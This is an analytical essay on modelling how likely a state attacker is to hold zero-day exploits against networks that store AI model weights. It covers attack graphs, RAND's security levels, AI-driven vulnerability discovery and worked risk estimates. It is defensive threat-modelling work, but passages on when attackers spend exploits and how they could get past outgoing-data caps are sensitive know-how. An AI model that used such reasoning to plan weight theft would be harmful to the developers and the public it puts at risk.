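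A product that never appears in such a collection shouldn't get a rate of zero. If a group gains 0.21 exploits a year for a product, it has about a 5% chance of gaining none in 14 years. A product with no recorded exploits could therefore have any rate from zero to roughly 0.2, and with a two-year lifetime, h could be anything up to 0.34.

### Why counts of attacks are too low

Public records of zero-day attacks look like a more direct source for r. Jibunoh and colleagues cite Google's count of at least 75 zero-days in 2024. Google's longer-running collection averages about 32 a year for 2014–2025, across all attackers and products.

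BUSBY alone gained about 15 exploits a year in an earlier period. If ten groups worldwide were as productive, together they would have gained around 150 a year, several times the number that Google's collection records. Ten is only a guess, but very few such groups would be enough to exceed the public count.

An exploit appears in that count only if the attacker uses it, since an exploit held in reserve leaves no trace. Someone must then notice the attack, work out that it used an unknown flaw and tell the public. Bilge and Dumitras give some idea of how often these later steps fail. Of the 18 zero-day vulnerabilities they found, 11 had not previously been known as zero-days, so the public record had missed about three in five. Those attacks were also among the easier ones to find, because they left malicious files on ordinary computers and someone eventually identified the flaw. An exploit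 that a state uses twice against carefully chosen targets would be less likely to be found.

The two large public collections of records also leave out hardware flaws, and they probably favour well-known products. Tierney and colleagues noticed that companies with many users keep better records, and 97 of their 233 cases were in Microsoft products. A specialised management controller in an AI cluster could be easy to exploit and still not appear in either collection.

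Changes in the count from year to year are also hard to interpret. Jibunoh and colleagues report that vendors have been disclosing more zero-days themselves since 2021. If the count rises, attackers may be using more exploits or defenders may be catching more of them, and these two explanations have opposite implications for how many exploits remain hidden.

For a single attacker, though, the total count can be misleading in the other direction, because it combines the exploits of every government, criminal and surveillance company that was caught using them. Dividing 75 by the number of products in a network and using the result as r would introduce two large errors that might not cancel out. The counts are more useful for comparing products. If attackers have repeatedly used zero-days against one brand of gateway, r for that brand is probably well above average.

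### What AI-driven discovery may change

All these rates and lifetimes come from a period when finding a serious flaw usually took a skilled person's time. RAND's exploit data end in 2016, and the data that Tierney and colleagues used end in 2022. AI systems have since begun to find flaws in large numbers, so the older figures can't serve as estimates for today.

Google's Big Sleep project reported in 2024 that a language model had found vulnerabilities in software people were using. Mishra also cites results from the AI company Anthropic, whose Claude Opus 4.6 model found more than 500 vulnerabilities and whose later Mythos Preview model found thousands of zero-days across every major operating system and browser. In Anthropic's testing, Mythos Preview succeeded in 72.4% of its attempts to develop an exploit. Jibunoh and colleagues describe the Mythos findings more cautiously, as reported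 rather than established.

These are the developers' own results, and none of them is a value of r. A success rate in exploit development depends on the flaws and protections in the test, and it doesn't measure how many exploits a given state would gain for a given gateway. It may be better evidence of who can become a serious attacker. Ablon found that BUSBY developed over 70% of its exploits within a month, so turning a flaw into a working tool was already fairly quick for experts. For a group without such experts, this step could have been the main obstacle, and a model that does the work would remove that obstacle.

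The same tools help defenders. Jibunoh and colleagues describe how Google uses language models to write tests that expose flaws in open-source software and to propose fixes for humans to review. Once a developer fixes a flaw, even an attacker who has known about it for years can't use it on an updated machine. In the formula, AI discovery by attackers raises r, while AI discovery by defenders shortens L.

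It also affects r, because a flaw that defenders find first is no longer there for the attacker to find. Suppose developers add five exploitable flaws a year to a product, and the attacker finds one in 25 of them before defenders do. Then r is 0.2. Suppose also that defenders take 6.9 years on average to find and fix each flaw. If either side, or both, becomes ten times as fast, the long-run results are:

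| Change in speed of discovery | r | L in years | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 6.9 | 0.75 |
| Attacker ten times as fast | 1.5 | 6.9 | Over 0.99 |
| Defenders ten times as fast | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| Both ten times as fast | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.13 |

When both sides speed up equally, the attacker still finds one flaw in 25 first, but each exploit lasts a tenth as long. On these assumptions, faster discovery for everyone favours the defender in the long run. The model is crude, and I wouldn't base a security decision on its last column, but it shows that h need not rise much when many more flaws are found.

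Which side speeds up first also matters. Suppose the attacker becomes ten times as fast a year before the defenders do. A product like this one starts with more than 30 undiscovered flaws, so the attacker has plenty to find. By the end of that year, the attacker's expected stock has risen from 1.4 to 3.0, and h from 0.75 to 0.95. A state service could gain this lead by getting a capable model early, or by building its own and keeping it private.

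Faster discovery also can't make L shorter than the time needed to write and install a patch. Operators may put off updating drivers or management controllers because the updates interrupt long training jobs. If that adds three months to the life of each exploit, h in the last row of the table rises from 0.13 to 0.17. A surge in flaws found by AI could lengthen the delay, since developers have to check every report and administrators have to install every fix.

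It is also unclear whether defenders are finding the flaws that attackers hold. Ablon suggests that low rediscovery rates may mean vulnerabilities are dense, in which case fixing any one gives only modest protection. Thousands of fixes spread over every operating system and browser might then leave a particular state's stock of exploits almost intact. But if one product has about 30 flaws, the attacker holds a random sample of them, and defenders fix 20, the attacker's stock for that product falls by about two-thirds. Attackers who use similar models to the defenders may lose even more, because they will tend to find the same flaws.

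Three measurements would help settle the net effect on h. The first is the age of the flaws that AI tools find, since many old ones would mean that defenders are clearing the backlog. The second is the time from a report to an installed patch, measured on the operator's own machines. The third, and most useful, is the share of AI-found flaws that attackers were already exploiting, because it measures the overlap directly. Until these data exist for the products in a network, an analyst can calculate h with the older rates, then again with r several times higher and with L several times shorter, and report the range.

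## Representing a state attacker's stock and capacity to find more

The holding probability h for a product depends on who is attacking. Suppose exploits for a popular gateway last two years on average. If a criminal group gains one every 50 years, h is 0.04. If a state service with its own researchers gains one every two years, h is 0.63. A single value between these would be wrong for both attackers. A state service without an exploit for the gateway can also assign people to find one, but the stock formula doesn't account for this because it uses a fixed rate of gaining exploits.

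### Adding the attacker to the graph

The analyst can deal with the first problem by adding an attacker-type node above the capability nodes. Its values are the types of attacker under consideration, and an arrow runs from it to every capability node, which then has a separate h for each type. The overall probability is a sum over the types:

P(compromise) = Σ P(type) × P(compromise, given that type)

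The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the only route to the weights needs exploits for two products that share no code, and that every exploit works. Assume also that, within each type, whether the attacker holds one exploit is independent of whether it holds the other.

| Attacker type | Probability of this type | h for each product | Probability of compromise, given this type | Contribution to the total |
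|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.002 |
| State, standard operation | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.023 |
| State, top-priority operation | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.032 |

The total is about 0.056. More than half of it comes from the case where the attacker is a top-priority operation, which has a probability of only 5%.

The new node also links products that have no code in common. Before any attack, the probability that the attacker holds an exploit for the second product is 0.15. If the defender then discovers that the attacker used an unknown flaw in the first product, a criminal group becomes a less likely culprit, and the probability for the second product rises to 0.375. (Averaging h over the types before multiplying loses this link, an error that the worked estimate later measures.)

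The probabilities assigned to attacker types are close to guesswork. If an analyst adds many amateurs to the list of possible attackers, the total probability of compromise falls, even though the network is no safer from a state. An analyst protecting weights from a particular state should therefore set the type node to that attacker and report the result, which is 0.64 here for a top-priority operation.

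The sum also covers only one attacker. Several may try in the same year, and treating them as independent can be a mistake. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's review of zero-days exploited in 2025, reports signs that espionage groups linked to China increasingly share exploits. If five groups each have an independent 0.2 probability of holding an exploit, the probability that at least one holds it is 0.67, but if they all draw on one shared stock, it is only 0.2. Groups that share exploits should therefore have a common capability node.

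### RAND's two state categories

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report based on interviews with about 30 experts, defines five categories of hacking operation, based on people, time and money, that can serve as attacker types. The two highest, labelled OC4 and OC5, are mostly state operations. The report also scores each category from 1 to 5 on how likely it is to succeed with each of 38 attack methods.

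| | Standard operation (OC4) | Top-priority operation (OC5) |
|---|---|---|
| People | About 100 | About 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge |
| Time and budget | One year, up to $10 million | Several years, up to $1 billion |
| How often | The top countries can run more than 100 a year | A handful |
| Score for finding and exploiting individual zero-days | 5 | 5 |
| Score for direct access to zero-days at scale | 4 | 5 |

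A score of 5 means more than an 80% chance of success, and 4 means 60–80%. Criminal syndicates and insiders, the next category down, score 4 for individual zero-days but only 2 (20–40%) for access at scale.

These scores shouldn't be used as values of h in a graph, because they combine the chances that a flaw exists, that the attacker can exploit it and that the attacker is willing to. They also apply to a target with only basic security, and an attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker any closer to the weights. A score of 5 therefore means the attacker can probably exploit something useful somewhere in the company. Suppose the company runs 50 independent products that would help an attacker, each with an h of only 0.05. The attacker then holds at least one useful exploit with probability 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.92. That would earn the top score, even though the attacker probably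 can't exploit a given product.

RAND also found that the experts agreed much less about state attackers than about amateurs and criminals, and direct access to zero-days at scale was one of the most disputed methods. Some thought that defences good enough to stop criminals would stop everyone, while others thought that no system could significantly hinder a top-priority operation.

### Why the size of the stock matters so much

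RAND treats access at scale as a separate method because an attacker with 50 zero-days poses a different problem from one with two. Suppose a network could contain any of 200 common products, and an attacker holds exploits for a random selection of them. To get in, the attacker needs exploits for two particular products. With two exploits in stock, the chance of holding the right pair is 1 in 19,900. With 50, it is about 1 in 16, so having 25 times as many exploits makes the attacker over 1,200 times as likely to hold the right pair.

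States can build a large stock of zero-days without relying on their own researchers. According to RAND, a Chinese law requires people who find zero-days to tell the state before they tell the product's maker. Chinese groups have also obtained exploits from America's National Security Agency years before the public learned of them. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told Cybersecurity Dive that China's system for developing zero-days includes industry, academia and government.

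Exploits from early reports may not last long, because the vendor usually hears about the flaw soon afterwards, but they can still matter. If a state learns of two flaws a year in a product and each stays usable for 60 days, its expected stock from this source is 0.33 and h is 0.28. (Once the vendor knows, the flaw is no longer a zero-day in the narrow sense. It still belongs in the same capability node, since a scan wouldn't find it.)

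A single theft can supply exploits for many products at once. An analyst who thinks such a theft is likely can add another shared parent, "the attacker has stolen a collection of exploits", and give every capability node a higher h when that parent is true.

### Finding or buying what is missing

An attacker with time can work on the products it meets. Let h₀ be the probability that it already holds an exploit for a product, and a the rate at which it finds usable ones once it starts work. After t years:

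h(t) = 1 − (1 − h₀) × exp(−at)

With h₀ = 0.3 and one exploit a year, h after one year is 1 − 0.7 × 0.37, or about 0.74. The table covers an attacker who needs exploits for several products and assigns a separate team to each.

| Time spent on research | One product | Two products | Four products | Eight products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.008 | 0.00007 |
| One year | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
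| Two years | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.45 |

The numbers of products match the numbers of independent defence layers that RAND recommends: two against criminals and insiders, four against standard state operations and eight against top-priority ones. A layer is independent if it should hold even after an attacker has broken all the others. RAND says four layers are necessary because states have large numbers of zero-days, but the figures come from consulting experts rather than a calculation.

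Eight layers of software products with these probabilities give excellent protection against an attacker limited to its existing stock, but only slightly better than even odds of stopping one that can spend two years on research. That attacker makes progress on all eight products at the same time, so adding more of them helps less than one would expect from the first row. A layer that no software exploit can defeat, such as a physical limit on how much data can leave, would help more.

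The formula favours the attacker by assuming that it finds exploits at a steady rate, however well the vendor has cleaned up the product, and that exploits never expire. The 0.74 is therefore the probability that the attacker has had a usable exploit at some time during the year, which is the right measure if it can attack as soon as it has one. If exploits last two years on average, the probability of having a working one on the last day of the year is 0.63. An attacker that needs several exploits before starting may lose some while waiting for the others.

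The table also assumes that the attacker knows from the start which products it will meet. The attacker may easily identify a gateway on the internet but not the storage software behind it. If it has to break through each product before it can identify the next and start work on it, the research times add up. For four products, the probability of success within a year falls from 0.30 to 0.16. Keeping the list of internal products secret therefore helps the defender, provided the attacker has no insider and hasn't stolen the list.

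Attackers also find vulnerabilities faster when they have the source code. Charrier and colleagues describe a 2025 campaign, which they attribute to Chinese espionage groups, that took intellectual property from technology companies, potentially including source code. They warn that the attackers could use it to find new flaws in those companies' products and then attack the customers. In a model of an AI cluster, a break-in at a supplier is a reason to raise *a* for everything from that supplier.

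A state can also buy exploits, since even the most expensive zero-days in RAND's 2024 report cost about $2.5 million. But sellers probably concentrate on products that many customers want to attack. An analyst can therefore increase *a* to account for purchases when modelling a popular operating system, but should increase it only slightly for a specialised management controller.

### Holding an exploit and spending it

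A state that holds an exploit may decide not to use it on a particular target, because each use gives defenders a chance to detect it and develop a patch that could make it useless everywhere. If each use has a 2% chance of exposing the exploit, the attacker can expect about 50 uses from it, compared with five if the chance is 20%.

A simple rule for when the attacker should go ahead is:

p × V > d × W

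Here V is the value of the target to the attacker, p is the probability that the exploit achieves the attacker's goal, W is the value of the exploit's future uses, and d is the probability that this use exposes it. With p = 0.5 and d = 0.2, the attacker should use the exploit on any target for which V is more than 40% of W.

The graph can represent the attacker's willingness to use its exploits as a node with probability u, so that a step succeeds only if the attacker holds the exploit, is willing to use it and finds that it works on the machine. One node should normally cover the whole operation, because an attacker that decides the target is worth its exploits has decided this for most of the route. If the attacker needs four exploits and u is 0.5, a single willingness node halves the probability of a break-in, whereas a separate, independent node for each exploit cuts it by a factor of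 16.

For a top-priority operation against frontier model weights, u should be close to 1. RAND defines these as the few operations a state cares about most, and a state that assigns 1,000 people to one is unlikely to refuse to risk an exploit on it. A lower u makes more sense for standard operations, where the attacker needs the same tools for many other targets.

Willingness also depends on the attacker's other options. An attacker who can log in with a stolen password has no reason to risk an exploit. If the defender makes passwords much harder to steal, the same attacker may decide to use the exploit. An analyst who estimates u from attacks on poorly defended companies will therefore set it too low for a well-defended one.

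### What the highest security level asks for

RAND pairs each category of attacker with a security level, and Security Level 5 (SL5) is meant to stop most top-priority state operations. SL5 requires the eight layers, a completely isolated network for weights that aren't in production use, and a security team that looks for zero-days itself. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve. It also thought that off-the-shelf products and standard industry methods were not enough to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

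Later work has tried to turn this into a plan. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo calls for a national effort to reach that level (SL5) and warns that AI will increasingly help attackers with fewer resources. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), adopts RAND's top category of attacker. The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, several of which change the attack graph in ways that don't depend on knowing h.

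The draft bans all connections between the protected network and outside networks. This removes every placeholder that starts from the internet, but routes through suppliers, insiders and storage devices remain. The analyst still needs to draw those routes, because RAND estimates that top-priority operations have a 60–80% chance of gaining digital access to an isolated network, compared with 20–40% for standard ones.

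Thiergart and colleagues require at least two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, on each link between the protected network's sites. An attacker then needs two exploits instead of one, as long as the devices have no important code in common. The draft defines "different suppliers" as different manufacturers, so the devices could still share a library. It also leaves open whether several such devices could secure a long-distance link against a state.

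The most useful measure against a large stock of exploits is probably the limit on outgoing data. The draft keeps the weights in enclaves, isolated parts of the network, and requires hardware that caps how fast data can leave them. The cap should hold even if the attacker has taken over the software inside undetected. RAND's suggested benchmark for the level below is to let out no more than about 5% of the weights' size in a year, so a full copy would take 20 years. But RAND also advises assuming that a thief might need only a tenth or less of the stored data, since compressed or partial weights can still be useful, and the theft would then take two years or less.

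The graph should treat "the attacker can read the weights" and "the attacker has copied the weights out" as separate conditions, with the cap on outgoing data between them. To get past the cap, the attacker has to either stay undetected long enough to copy the weights out slowly, defeat the hardware that enforces the cap, or carry the data out some other way. The hardware needs its own placeholder, though the attacker may have to tamper with it physically or through its supplier. Thiergart and colleagues add that the cap works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that legitimately need to leave.

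### Operations that used zero-days

Well-resourced attackers have used several zero-days against one target. Stuxnet used at least four. RAND also cites Operation Triangulation, in which attackers used four zero-days to spy on employees of the security company Kaspersky through their iPhones. Nobody has publicly proved who was behind that operation, but the effort and the choice of target suggest a state.

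Either attacker might still have failed to get through a network with k = 4, because the exploits have to match the products on the route. In Operation Triangulation, the attackers used all four flaws against one type of phone. Charrier and colleagues say that several of the exploit chains discovered in 2025, mostly against mobile devices, contained three or more vulnerabilities.

For a well-protected product like a phone, a usable exploit may therefore be a whole chain, so h should be the probability of holding the complete chain. Drawing four placeholders independently, each with an h of 0.3, would give a probability of about 0.008. That is probably far too low, because a team that has found three parts of a chain has a strong reason to finish it.

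Google tracked 90 zero-days in 2025, of which 21 affected security and networking products. Just over half of the zero-day use that it attributed to state espionage groups involved such products, or edge devices such as routers and gateways. Chinese groups used at least ten zero-days, compared with about five in 2024 and 12 in 2023, and continued to focus on edge devices. Many of these devices can't run intrusion-detection software, so attackers can stay on them for a long time. An analyst modelling a state attacker should therefore give the remote-access gateway and the firewall a higher h than most of the products behind them.

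These counts don't even cover all the detected activity. The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026) reports that Google could link only 42 of the 90 to a type of attacker. It attributed 18 to commercial surveillance vendors, which sell hacking tools to governments and other customers, and 15 to state espionage groups. A government with few researchers of its own may therefore have good exploits for phones and poor ones for servers. The attacker types in a graph should reflect which exploits attackers can get as well as which country they work for.

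Yearly figures for a single country vary too much to use directly. Google attributed five zero-days to North Korean groups in 2024 and none in 2025, but setting their h to zero would be rash.

### Operations that didn't need them

States also break in without zero-days. RAND lists several break-ins that investigators have since blamed on states. In 2015, attackers used targeted phishing emails to steal logins and gain control of part of Ukraine's power grid. The breach of the US government's personnel office is thought to have started with legitimate credentials obtained by deception. RAND also cites Google Cloud's finding that weak passwords account for nearly half of security incidents on its customers' accounts. That figure covers all kinds of attacker, but Google Cloud also found that state attackers consistently exploit weak passwords.

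Two Chinese campaigns are the best-known recent examples of state attackers getting in through published flaws. In February 2024, American agencies reported that a group called Volt Typhoon had kept access to some critical infrastructure networks for at least five years. It often got in through published flaws in network devices and then used stolen administrator logins, but the agencies also described it as skilled at finding and using zero-days. In August 2025, American and allied agencies reported that Salt Typhoon and related groups had broken into telecoms companies in many countries. These groups had considerable success with published flaws, and the agencies had not seen them use a zero-day. Neither report gives the share of break-ins that began with a published flaw or with a zero-day.

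A state attacker's graph also needs routes that don't depend on a zero-day, such as stolen logins. Suppose an attacker has a 0.3 probability of holding an exploit for the gateway and an independent 0.5 probability of stealing a working login. If either is enough to get past the gateway, the attacker succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. A model with only the zero-day route would give 0.3, less than half of that.

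The campaigns are much weaker evidence about h than about u, because a group that gets in with a password may be saving a suitable exploit.

Like the public counts of zero-days, all of this evidence, including Stuxnet and Operation Triangulation, comes from operations that somebody detected. Triangulation targeted employees of a security company, who are unusually likely to notice something odd on their phones. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

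It is hard to predict how this affects the apparent share of operations that use zero-days. Suppose states run 100 operations with zero-days and 100 without, and defenders detect 10% of the first group and 30% of the second. Zero-days would then appear in 25% of known cases instead of 50%. But the detection rates could also be reversed, because an intruder with a valid login looks much like an employee, and Volt Typhoon went unnoticed for years that way. Zero-days would then appear in 75% of known cases. Without knowing the detection rates, an analyst can't work out from the public record how often states use zero-days, and has no good reason to lower a state's h because its known campaigns relied on passwords.

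## A worked estimate for a network that holds model weights

Public evidence isn't enough to determine a state attacker's holding probability, h, but a small example shows how much the estimate depends on it. The example compares two versions of one network, each facing a weaker and a stronger attacker. The weaker attacker has an h of 0.08 for every product, the default that Zhang and colleagues proposed. The stronger attacker has an h of 0.8, the value used earlier for a top-priority state operation. All the inputs are illustrative, and neither value of h is an estimate for a real service.

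The attacker starts on the internet and wants to read the weights.

| Target | Product in design A | Product in design B | What the attacker needs first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-access gateway | Gateway software | Gateway software | A connection from the internet |
| Employee's workstation | Browser | Browser | An employee who opens a malicious page |
| Cluster's control system | X | X | Control of the gateway or the workstation |
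| Weight store | X | Y | Control of the control system |

In design A, product X might be a remote-administration service that runs on both cluster machines. The attacker needs an exploit for X and one for either the gateway or the browser, so k is 2. In design B, the attacker also needs an exploit for Y, so k is 3.

Each exploit the attacker holds works on any given machine with probability 0.9, independently of the other machines. For a given attacker type, holding one exploit is independent of holding another. The example also assumes that an employee opens the malicious page, that the attacker is willing to use every exploit it has, and that it gets one attempt at each machine. The example ends when the attacker can read the weights and does not include copying them out.

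### The calculation

For the weaker attacker in design A, the steps are:

1. The attacker gets in through the gateway with probability 0.08 × 0.9 = 0.072. The figure for the browser is the same.
2. At least one of the two entrances works with probability 1 − 0.928 × 0.928 ≈ 0.139.
3. The attacker captures both cluster machines with probability 0.08 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0648. The 0.08 appears only once because both machines depend on the capability node for X.
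4. The attacker reaches the weights with probability 0.139 × 0.0648 ≈ 0.0090, or 0.90%.

Only step 3 changes in design B. The attacker now needs exploits for two products, so the probability of capturing both machines is 0.072 × 0.072 ≈ 0.0052. Multiplying by 0.139 gives about 0.0007, or 0.07%.

Leaving out the capability node would give design A the same 0.07%. Step 4 also assumes that the entrances and the cluster share no product. If the gateway ran X too, a single exploit could take the attacker to the weights, and the analyst couldn't simply multiply the two probabilities.

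For the stronger attacker, each entrance works with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and at least one works with probability 0.92. Once inside, the attacker captures the cluster with probability 0.648 in design A and 0.518 in design B. The overall probability of capture is therefore 60% in design A and 48% in design B.

### What one more exploit is worth

Let E be the probability that at least one entrance works. The two designs then differ by a single factor of h:

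- Design A: E × h × 0.9²
- Design B: E × h² × 0.9²

Dividing the first by the second gives 1/h, so requiring one more distinct exploit divides the risk by 12.5 for the weaker attacker but only by 1.25 for the stronger one.

| h for every product | Design A (k = 2) | Design B (k = 3) | A divided by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.90% | 0.07% | 12.5 |
| 0.3 | 11% | 3.4% | 3.3 |
| 0.8 | 60% | 48% | 1.25 |
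| 1 | 80% | 80% | 1 |

An attacker who is certain to hold every exploit fails 20% of the time against both designs, and only because exploits sometimes don't work.

Albanese and colleagues also argue for counting zero-days on the grounds that one attacker is unlikely to have many of them at once. The last column shows that this argument is strong when h is small but weakens as h approaches 1.

Strictly, the h in this result is the attacker's probability of holding an exploit for the added product. If the stronger attacker had only a 0.3 chance of holding an exploit for Y, design B would cut its probability of success from 60% to 18% rather than to 48%. A third product that merely differs from X achieves little, so an operator should look for one that the attacker probably can't exploit. The gain also depends on every route passing through Y. If the attacker could reach the weights through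 a backup server that ran X, adding Y to the main store would leave that route as easy as before.

Moving from A to B can be worthwhile even where the ratio is small. It lowers the stronger attacker's chance of success by 12 percentage points and the weaker attacker's by less than one point. If theft of the weights would be a disaster, a 12-point reduction may justify considerable expense.

The best improvement can also differ between the attackers. Suppose the operator keeps design A but closes the browser route, for example by moving all web browsing to machines that can't connect to the cluster. This leaves k at 2.

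| Change to design A | Weaker attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90% | 60% |
| Close the browser route | 0.47% | 47% |
| Use a different product on the weight store (design B) | 0.07% | 48% |

The third product is clearly the better choice against the weaker attacker, but closing an entrance is slightly better against the stronger one, even though it doesn't raise k. With these inputs, the ranking reverses when h reaches about 0.76.

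Misjudging the attacker does more damage than choosing the wrong design. The value 0.08 is an assumption about attackers' capabilities. Zhang and colleagues warn that any such assumption may weaken security if it is false, yet they give this as a reason to use one value for every product. An analyst who used 0.08 for the stronger attacker would understate the risk to design A by a factor of 66 and the risk to design B by a factor of more than 600. The error is larger for B because the analyst repeats it for each exploit the attacker needs.

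### Averaging over attackers

Suppose now that the operator doesn't know which attacker will come, and thinks there is a 10% chance of the stronger one. The correct total is again the weighted average of the results for the two types:

- Design A: 0.9 × 0.90% + 0.1 × 60% ≈ 6.8%
- Design B: 0.9 × 0.07% + 0.1 × 48% ≈ 4.8%

Averaging h first gives 0.9 × 0.08 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.152. Running the calculation once with that value gives much lower answers, though the analyst then has only one attacker to model.

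| | Design A | Design B | A divided by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the two results | 6.8% | 4.8% | 1.4 |
| Result for the average h | 3.1% | 0.48% | 6.6 |

The average h is the right probability that the attacker holds any one exploit. Using it for each exploit is wrong when the attacker needs several, because this assumes the same attacker could be strong when attacking the gateway and weak when attacking the control system.

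The error from averaging h grows with the number of exploits. The true probability of holding two particular exploits is 0.9 × 0.08² + 0.1 × 0.8² ≈ 0.070, about three times 0.152². For three exploits, the true probability is about 15 times 0.152³. Design B needs three exploits on every route, so averaging h understates its risk tenfold, but understates design A's only about twofold. An operator who relied on the average would expect the new product to cut the risk by more than five-sixths, when it actually cuts it by less than a third.

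Even the correct mixture is easy to misread because it depends heavily on a guess. The stronger attacker accounts for 88% of the total in design A and 99% in design B, so B's total of 4.8% is almost entirely the guessed 10% chance of meeting that attacker multiplied by the attacker's 48% chance of success. If the chance of meeting the stronger attacker were 20%, B's total would be 9.6%.

### Assuming the attacker holds an exploit

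The model can also help an operator decide which product to worry about most. To do this, the analyst sets one capability node to true, as if the attacker certainly held that exploit, and recalculates the risk. The other nodes keep their probabilities. These are the results for the weaker attacker:

| Exploit the attacker certainly holds | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90% | 0.07% |
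| Gateway | 5.9% | 0.47% |
| Browser | 5.9% | 0.47% |
| X | 11.2% | 0.90% |
| Y | Not used | 0.90% |

For X in design A, the calculation is 0.139 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.112. For the gateway, the attacker now gets in unless both the gateway exploit and the browser route fail, so the probability of entry is 1 − 0.1 × 0.928 ≈ 0.907. Multiplying by 0.0648 gives 0.059.

X ranks first in design A because every route needs it, whereas the attacker can use the browser instead of the gateway. In design B, an attacker who already has X still needs an entrance and an exploit for Y. This is as hard as attacking design A starting with nothing, so both figures are 0.90%.

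The advantage of this method is that a product's score doesn't depend on its own h. X would score 11.2% whether the analyst put the chance that the attacker holds an exploit for it at one in a thousand or one in two. An operator can therefore identify X as the product whose failure would do the most harm without first estimating how likely that failure is.

The score still depends on the estimates for the other products. If the analyst raises h for X from 0.08 to 0.2 and leaves the rest alone, the score for X stays at 11.2%, but the gateway's rises from 5.9% to 14.7%, overtaking X when h for X passes about 0.15. But if all three products in design A have the same h, X ranks first at every value below 1. Repeating the ranking with several sets of inputs shows which products stay near the top, and those are worth acting on first.

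Nuclear engineers use the same calculation to rank the parts of a reactor. They calculate the risk assuming a component has failed, divide it by the ordinary risk, and call the ratio the risk achievement worth. Here it is 12.5 for X and 6.5 for the gateway. *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, a 2000 letter from an advisory committee of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes it as one of two measures in common use. The other, Fussell-Vesely, is roughly the share of the risk that would disappear if the component never failed, which is 100% for X and 48% for the gateway. That share depends on the product's own h, so it is a better guide to how much a repair would reduce the risk than to how much an unexpected vulnerability would raise it. The committee noted that different measures give different insights, and that an expert panel makes the final decision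 about which components matter.

Another NRC document gives a reason to prefer rankings to totals. It describes the overall probabilities from a reactor risk assessment as "among the weakest results", though still useful with caution. Under one rule, a plant owner renewing a licence could use such an assessment to add an item for review but never to remove one. The document criticises this as inconsistent with the maintenance rules, which allowed both. For an attack graph, the one-way rule seems sensible, because a high score is a good reason to examine a product, but a low score may only mean that the analyst missed a route through it.

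The same test works with more than one exploit. If the weaker attacker is certain to hold exploits for the gateway and X, it reaches the weights with probability 73% in design A but only 5.9% in design B. RAND recommends a similar test for independent layers of defence, in which testers examine each layer on its own and treat the whole system's security as failed if any layer fails.

If the model still contains both attacker types, the estimated risk depends on how the analyst enters the assumption that the attacker holds X. Entering it as evidence in the Bayesian network for design A raises the probability of the stronger attacker type from 10% to 53%, which gives a risk of 45%. Setting X to true while keeping the attacker types at 90% and 10% gives a risk of 18%. The 45% figure is right after an incident in which the attacker used an exploit for X. For ranking products, it is simpler to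 fix the attacker type, which avoids this discrepancy.

### Reporting the estimate

An operator who receives only the 6.8% figure can't tell that it combines a risk below 1% with one of 60%. The report should give a separate result for each attacker type, and show a combined figure only alongside the probabilities of the types. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report on protecting the research ideas behind AI models, similarly describes the security an organisation would probably need against an attacker with a stated capability, and leaves the choice of attacker to the reader.

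The report also needs a time window. The figures so far describe one operation, with the exploits the attacker holds on the day it starts. RAND notes that its own scores likewise apply to a single operation, and that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. How much it rises depends on who makes them:

- If ten weaker attackers with independent stocks each try once against design A, the chance that at least one succeeds is 8.6%.
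- If one weaker attacker keeps retrying with the same stock, its chance can't exceed 1.2%, because retries don't supply a missing exploit.
- If the stronger attacker spends a year on research, gaining one exploit a year for each product and losing none, its h rises from 0.8 to about 0.93. The results become 73% for design A and 68% for design B.

The results should be reported with their inputs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, recommends documenting what an attack requires, how capable the attackers are and where the threat model's boundaries lie. For this example, that means listing h for each product and attacker, the 0.9 for instance success, the assumption that an employee opens the malicious page, and the products the analyst treated as sharing no code. The last item is easy to leave out, but a flaw shared by X and Y would make design B equivalent to design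 A.

The example is most likely to mislead through what it leaves out. RAND scores 38 attack methods in nine categories, and the example covers little more than the two methods that involve finding or having access to zero-days. It omits published but unpatched flaws, stolen logins, bribed employees, malicious suppliers, physical break-ins and attempts to reconstruct the model from its answers. It also omits less protected copies of the weights and the emergency accounts that let a few administrators or lawyers bypass the normal controls. RAND warns that strong protection in one category doesn't make up for a gap in another.

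Even a small omitted risk can outweigh the difference between the designs. Suppose the weaker attacker also has an independent 2% chance of obtaining the weights through a bribed employee. Its total chance of success is then 2.9% in design A and 2.1% in design B. The third product still reduces the zero-day risk by a factor of 12.5, but the total risk falls by less than a third.

A short report on the example might therefore contain this table, with the inputs attached:

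| One operation, starting on a stated date | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker attacker (h = 0.08) | About 1% | Below 0.1% |
| Stronger attacker (h = 0.8) | About 60% | About 50% |
| Product to examine first | X | X and Y |
| Routes left out | Logins, insiders, suppliers, physical access, other copies | The same |

The rounding is deliberate. Writing 47.8% would suggest that someone had measured the 0.8.

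## Testing whether the results can be trusted

People who say they have validated an attack graph model may have tested any of three things:

- whether the program correctly calculates its own metric
- whether real attackers have more trouble with the networks that the metric ranks as safer
- whether the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that attackers get in about 10% of the time when the model gives them a 10% chance

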